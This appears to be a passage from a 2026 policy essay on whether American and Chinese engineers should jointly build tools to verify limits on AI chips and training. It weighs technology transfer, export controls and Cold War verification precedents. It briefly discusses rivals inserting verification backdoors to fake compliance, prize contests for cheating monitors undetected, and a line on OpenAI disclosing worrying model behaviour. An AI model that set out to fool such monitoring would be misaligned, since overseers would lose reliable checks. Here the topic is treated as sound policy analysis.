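A country can look for another country's large AI data centres on its own, because they are big buildings that use a great deal of electricity. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to do this with satellite images, infrared sensors and information about chip sales. But a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a useful supplement to their six layers of verification. To verify a limit on what the chips do, someone has to put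 a device inside the building or re-run the work.

### Publishing the design instead

Bucknall and colleagues argue for joint development, but their safeguard against sabotage is also a good argument against it. They warn that a rival who helps build a verification tool could insert a "verification backdoor" and later use it to fake compliance. To prevent this, they propose developing the tool openly and paying large bounties to anyone who finds a flaw. If that works, it should work equally well for a tool that one country builds alone and publishes for its rival to attack, which would make a joint project unnecessary.

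This reply is strong for software, which anyone can copy and examine. It is weaker for hardware, because a published design shows how a device should work but not whether the device in the data centre matches it. To check that, the rival's experts would need devices to take apart and chips to test them on, and once the builders supply those, the two sides are testing jointly.

Bounties also depend on people reporting the flaws they find, but joint development does too, so this is no reason to prefer it. An intelligence service that discovered a flaw might save it for cheating later, and an engineer on a joint team could also keep quiet about one.

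Bucknall and colleagues argue, more practically, that tools designed together are more likely to work with each country's existing equipment. A tap designed for Nvidia's chips may not work with Chinese ones. Engineers from both countries could solve this by working together, though they might also manage it by agreeing on a specification and building the tools separately.

### Why start before there is an agreement

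Employees of the leading American AI companies have asked for the tools to be ready in advance. Their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,324 employee signatures, including those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026).

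OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's hope to contribute to work led by the American government, alongside other laboratories and the open-source community. An "international effort" could include Chinese engineers, but it could equally be an American programme with a few allies.

Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied would need years of research. But they thought that in less than two years engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it. AI systems now do much more of the programming than they did then, so the software may come sooner, but someone still has to manufacture and install the devices.

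The history of CORRTEX also supports starting early. Eilers and a colleague began work on it in 1975 and first used it on an American test in 1976. Reagan proposed it to the Soviets in 1984, the joint experiment took place in 1988, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The Americans had a working instrument twelve years before the Soviets tested it with them, so the early work didn't have to be joint.

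The Institute for Progress recommends a similar order. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that tests advanced models, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would pay for test hardware and prizes. In one contest, teams would make mock agreements and win money for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. The consortium would also build a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. If governments needed an agreement before such tools existed, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

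The institute wants American officials to use the new dialogue with China to coordinate, by discussing which tools each side would accept so that each can develop its own accordingly. In a footnote, it acknowledges that the American government's involvement might make other countries trust the tools less. It says that ideally several governments would take part in the research or at least be able to observe it, but decides that speed probably matters more.

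Dong makes the Chinese case for starting now, and goes further on joint work. Dong rejects the common suggestion that the two countries should rebuild trust before cooperating, because Cold War arms control began without it. Dong also argues that, from Beijing's perspective, tests based on American companies' closed models can't be separated from those companies' interests, and concludes that verification should be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

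An American consortium that invited Chinese engineers only to attack its finished devices would not satisfy Dong's last condition. It would build tools sooner, but Chinese officials might later reject them for the reason given in the institute's footnote.

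## The objection that joint research transfers technology

American officials, for their part, might want to keep Chinese engineers out of such a consortium because the engineers would take home what they learned there. Technology transfer here means any know-how, tools or sensitive information that a rival gains through contact, whether or not anyone meant to share it.

Ahead of the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire had led policy on AI and China at Joe Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. The article argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. In McGuire's view, Beijing therefore treats safety talks as a way to get technology, as its diplomats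 showed in Geneva by complaining about chip controls.

McGuire recommends "maximum pressure", under which Washington would close the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy American chips, rent them through the cloud, smuggle them or use American tools to make their own. China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so McGuire thinks much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. A lead that long, he argues, would make Beijing more willing to accept limits and keep to them.

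The objection to joint research is that safety work often makes models more capable or exposes secrets, and that people who work side by side learn more than they would from a published paper. On this view, China would use what it learned for strategic advantage, and even a modest leak would outweigh the benefits of cooperation because the American lead does more for safety than cooperation could.

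### Chips for promises

McGuire doesn't take the argument that far, and the article never mentions joint research. McGuire accepts a dialogue if it deals only with safety and leaves export controls unchanged, and expects that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. McGuire also correctly points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes, although the Americans did give the Soviets designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of the weapons.

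Many supporters of export controls reject trading chips for safety promises. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, opposes any such deal but wants the US and Chinese governments to compare how they test models for extreme risks. Bucknall and colleagues, in a paper Singer co-wrote, judge verification research a suitable area for cooperation between rivals. So someone can oppose selling chips to China and still favour working with its scientists.

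Sebastian Mallaby, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. He and McGuire disagree about chips, and resolving that wouldn't settle whether Chinese and American engineers should attack a monitoring device together.

### Which work gives something away

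Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways in which cooperation could go wrong. It could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor. They rated each risk for four kinds of work:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
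|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

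Joint work on protocols carries the least risk of transferring technology because protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification is nearly as safe, since the two sides can agree in advance which claim they are checking. Shared computers are riskier because a partner could use them for something else.

Verification can still reveal secrets in two ways. Engineers who build a monitor into an AI chip may need to know a great deal about how the chip works, so some designers are trying to make devices that don't depend on the chip's details. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips could also notice what kind of security system guards them, and that knowledge would make it easier to steal a model's weights.

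These ratings are expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues didn't measure how much anyone had learned from a joint project, and they didn't define "minimal" with a number. They also rated whole areas, and two projects in the same area could differ more from each other than the areas do.

The objection is hardest to answer for elicitation, which means drawing out the most that a model can do. Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon have to try hard to get that help, because a terrorist would. But techniques that improve a model's performance in a test often improve it in ordinary use too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks. Some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. A good test also gives anyone who wants a dangerous ability a score to work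 towards.

Singer would allow the two sides to discuss how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. But they shouldn't explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist biology that developers feed into the models.

This seems sensible, but if American testers keep a better elicitation technique to themselves, a Chinese laboratory may honestly report that its model is safe when it isn't, and that model could harm Americans too. The size of this risk depends on how far apart the two countries' methods are. The gap may not be large. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's.

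### What people learn by working together

Some skills can't be fully taught in writing. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none had managed it from written sources alone, and that the teams that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

In AI, skills flowed in both directions through the research laboratory that Microsoft set up in Beijing in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Bucknall and colleagues write that ventures of this sort gave China's technology industry a significant boost. But in 2015 a team at the same laboratory also introduced residual networks, a way of training much deeper neural networks, which advanced the whole field.

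The objection is right that working together can transfer more knowledge than publishing does, but what is transferred depends on who takes part. An engineer who spends a year working on a network tap mostly learns how to build network taps. The skill of training the most advanced models would leak mainly if the people who have it joined the project, and a verification team could do without most of them. Chip designers would be harder to leave out, and they also have secrets to protect.

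Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk in writing a set of test questions together, but a joint testing exercise may also give foreign testers access to the systems that run the tests, and sometimes to the model.

American and Chinese researchers already collaborate often in ordinary science. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, although most American safety papers have no foreign author.

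The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules for exporting civilian technology, don't cover published information or the results of "fundamental research", meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The exemption covers a project's results but generally not the equipment and information used to produce them. A team that plans to publish everything may still need a licence to ship an advanced chip to China or to show a Chinese colleague a manufacturer's confidential design. Showing a controlled design to a Chinese citizen in California generally counts as exporting it to China.

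The choice of partner also matters. In 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to send them anything the regulations cover. People from both organisations have signed IDAIS statements.

A mixed team could therefore probably design a verification tool and publish every draft without a licence. Legal restrictions would apply when the team wanted to test the tool on controlled chips in China or use a chipmaker's secrets. For hardware, this is also the stage when a published design is no longer enough to convince the other side.

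### What China is accused of taking

In the summer of 2026, American officials accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to a Reuters report in CTV News. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, which makes a powerful model cheaper to build. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether companies like Moonshot had used advanced American chips illegally. Moonshot didn't respond to Reuters, and neither the accusation nor the open investigation proves wrongdoing. People in Washington disagreed about how much it mattered, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop".

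If the accusations are all true, Moonshot needed Fable's answers and a supply of chips, and it could have got both without meeting any American safety researchers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor Washington can control in whether China closes the gap. A joint project that ships no chips to China would not change that access. But the accusations do give American officials reason to expect that someone would exploit whatever a joint project exposed.

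An older case is closer to joint research. From the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with Chinese counterparts, including some from the academy that designs China's warheads. They discussed how to verify arms control and how to guard and track nuclear material. In 1998 they demonstrated such safeguards together at a nuclear research institute in Beijing.

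The exchanges ended amid the espionage scandal of 1999. A U.S. House committee chaired by Christopher Cox alleged that China had stolen secrets of the most advanced American warheads, and that Chinese scientists had used meetings with the American laboratories to coax out hints about weapons problems.

American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up its programme. They couldn't determine how much of China's progress came from espionage and how much from conversations with foreign scientists, published work, press leaks and its own research. The most notorious loss concerned the W-88 warhead, and the evidence for it was a Chinese document dated 1988, years before the exchanges started. Prosecutors never charged Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the scandal, with espionage. He pleaded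 guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling classified information.

A firmer but less famous case is that of Peter Lee, another physicist from the weapons laboratories. In 1997 he admitted that he had told Chinese scientists classified details of laser fusion research during a visit in 1985. The leak came about a decade before the exchanges, so cancelling them couldn't have prevented it. But critics of joint research have reason to fear this kind of leak, because it took only a conversation between specialists.

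### Agreeing on what each side may see

One way to answer this objection is to restrict what the partners can see. Bucknall and colleagues point to the sensor rules in the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which the United States, Russia and many European countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military sites. Crews could use only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance. For cameras this was about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. The host country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own.

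A verification project could work similarly. The partners would agree beforehand on the one question the tool must answer, and try it on test machines instead of in a working data centre. These limits would control what the tool collects better than what the engineers tell each other while designing it. Agreed limits can also collapse. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the following year.

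Chinese officials have their own suspicions. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to Chinese state television, has cautioned that Washington might use safety talks to hold back China's technology, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). This suspicion is understandable, since McGuire recommends both safety talks and maximum pressure in the same article.

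China also has grounds to worry about intelligence gathering. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argued in July that talks show Americans where China is heading with AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her asking whether the United States wants to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument makes the talks more appealing in Washington but probably less appealing in Beijing.

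Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes the same fear about products. China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua, still wants a regular joint technical working group, which would meet online or in third countries so that researchers needn't fear for their future travel. The group would exchange experience, so it would be closer to sharing results than to joint research. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which would be hard to reconcile with McGuire's advice.

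### What a lead can buy

Whether joint research is worth the risk of a leak depends partly on how much the American lead in AI improves safety. Anthropic is among the strongest defenders of that lead and argues that democracies must lead in AI. In a May 2026 policy memo, summarised by Domino Theory, the company warned that if Chinese models catch up, developers in both countries will rush to release products and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Clark (2025) told a House committee that the United States can manage the risks of powerful AI at home but not in China.

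In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. But he wanted the slowdown to be "limited by the lead" over China, in a passage that Shultz (2026) quotes and criticises in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

Amodei's limit depends on the size of the American lead. If the United States is eight months ahead and Chinese developers carry on at full speed, American companies can give up about eight months before they lose it. McGuire's controls might raise that to 18 or 24 months. If both countries slowed down equally, the gap would stay the same however long they did so, and the limit would no longer apply. But each would have to know that the other had really slowed down, so verification, if it worked, could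 allow a longer slowdown than the lead alone.

Amodei accepts that verifying Chinese compliance would be difficult. He would check American companies mainly by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. It is hard to imagine the US government letting Chinese inspectors into Anthropic on those terms, so checks between rivals have to reveal much less.

A lead also makes AI safer only if companies use it to work on safety. Shultz doubts that they do, and points out that OpenAI had just disclosed six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models. Critics of the controls, such as The Cairo Review in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, question whether the first developer to build something like human-level AI would win outright. If it would, even a small leak could be decisive, but otherwise a tool that worked would be worth a leak that saved Chinese developers a few weeks.

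Scientists and company leaders are divided. Bengio, Russell and the other IDAIS founders put cooperation first because they expect a loss of control to harm every country. Scher and Thiergart accept that a well-protected lead might substitute for cooperation for a while. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had disagreed two days earlier. All of these executives have a stake in the outcome. Huang sells chips, and CTV News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models.

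In November both companies went further. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed American legislation that would include audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still wanted to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on these limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.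 If Chinese laboratories joined, American and Chinese officials would both need some way to tell whether the scores were genuine.

### Controls and joint research together

Beijing may be hard to persuade to accept Amodei's combination. It called his September plan a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib would use the *threat* of throttling to get an agreement that binds both sides, which implies that Washington must be willing to hold back if China agrees.

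But rival powers can keep export controls and still do verification research together. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions while the United States and its allies were still restricting sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union. The scientists brought their own instruments, and nobody had to lift the restrictions.

The controls would make some of the work harder. A Chinese company with a data centre full of smuggled chips could hardly let inspectors count them, so Beijing might demand an amnesty before agreeing to any inspections. The more the controls push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, the less useful a tool designed for Nvidia's will be. Adapting it would take engineers who know the Chinese chips well, and Beijing would then be the side that had to decide how much of its technology to reveal.
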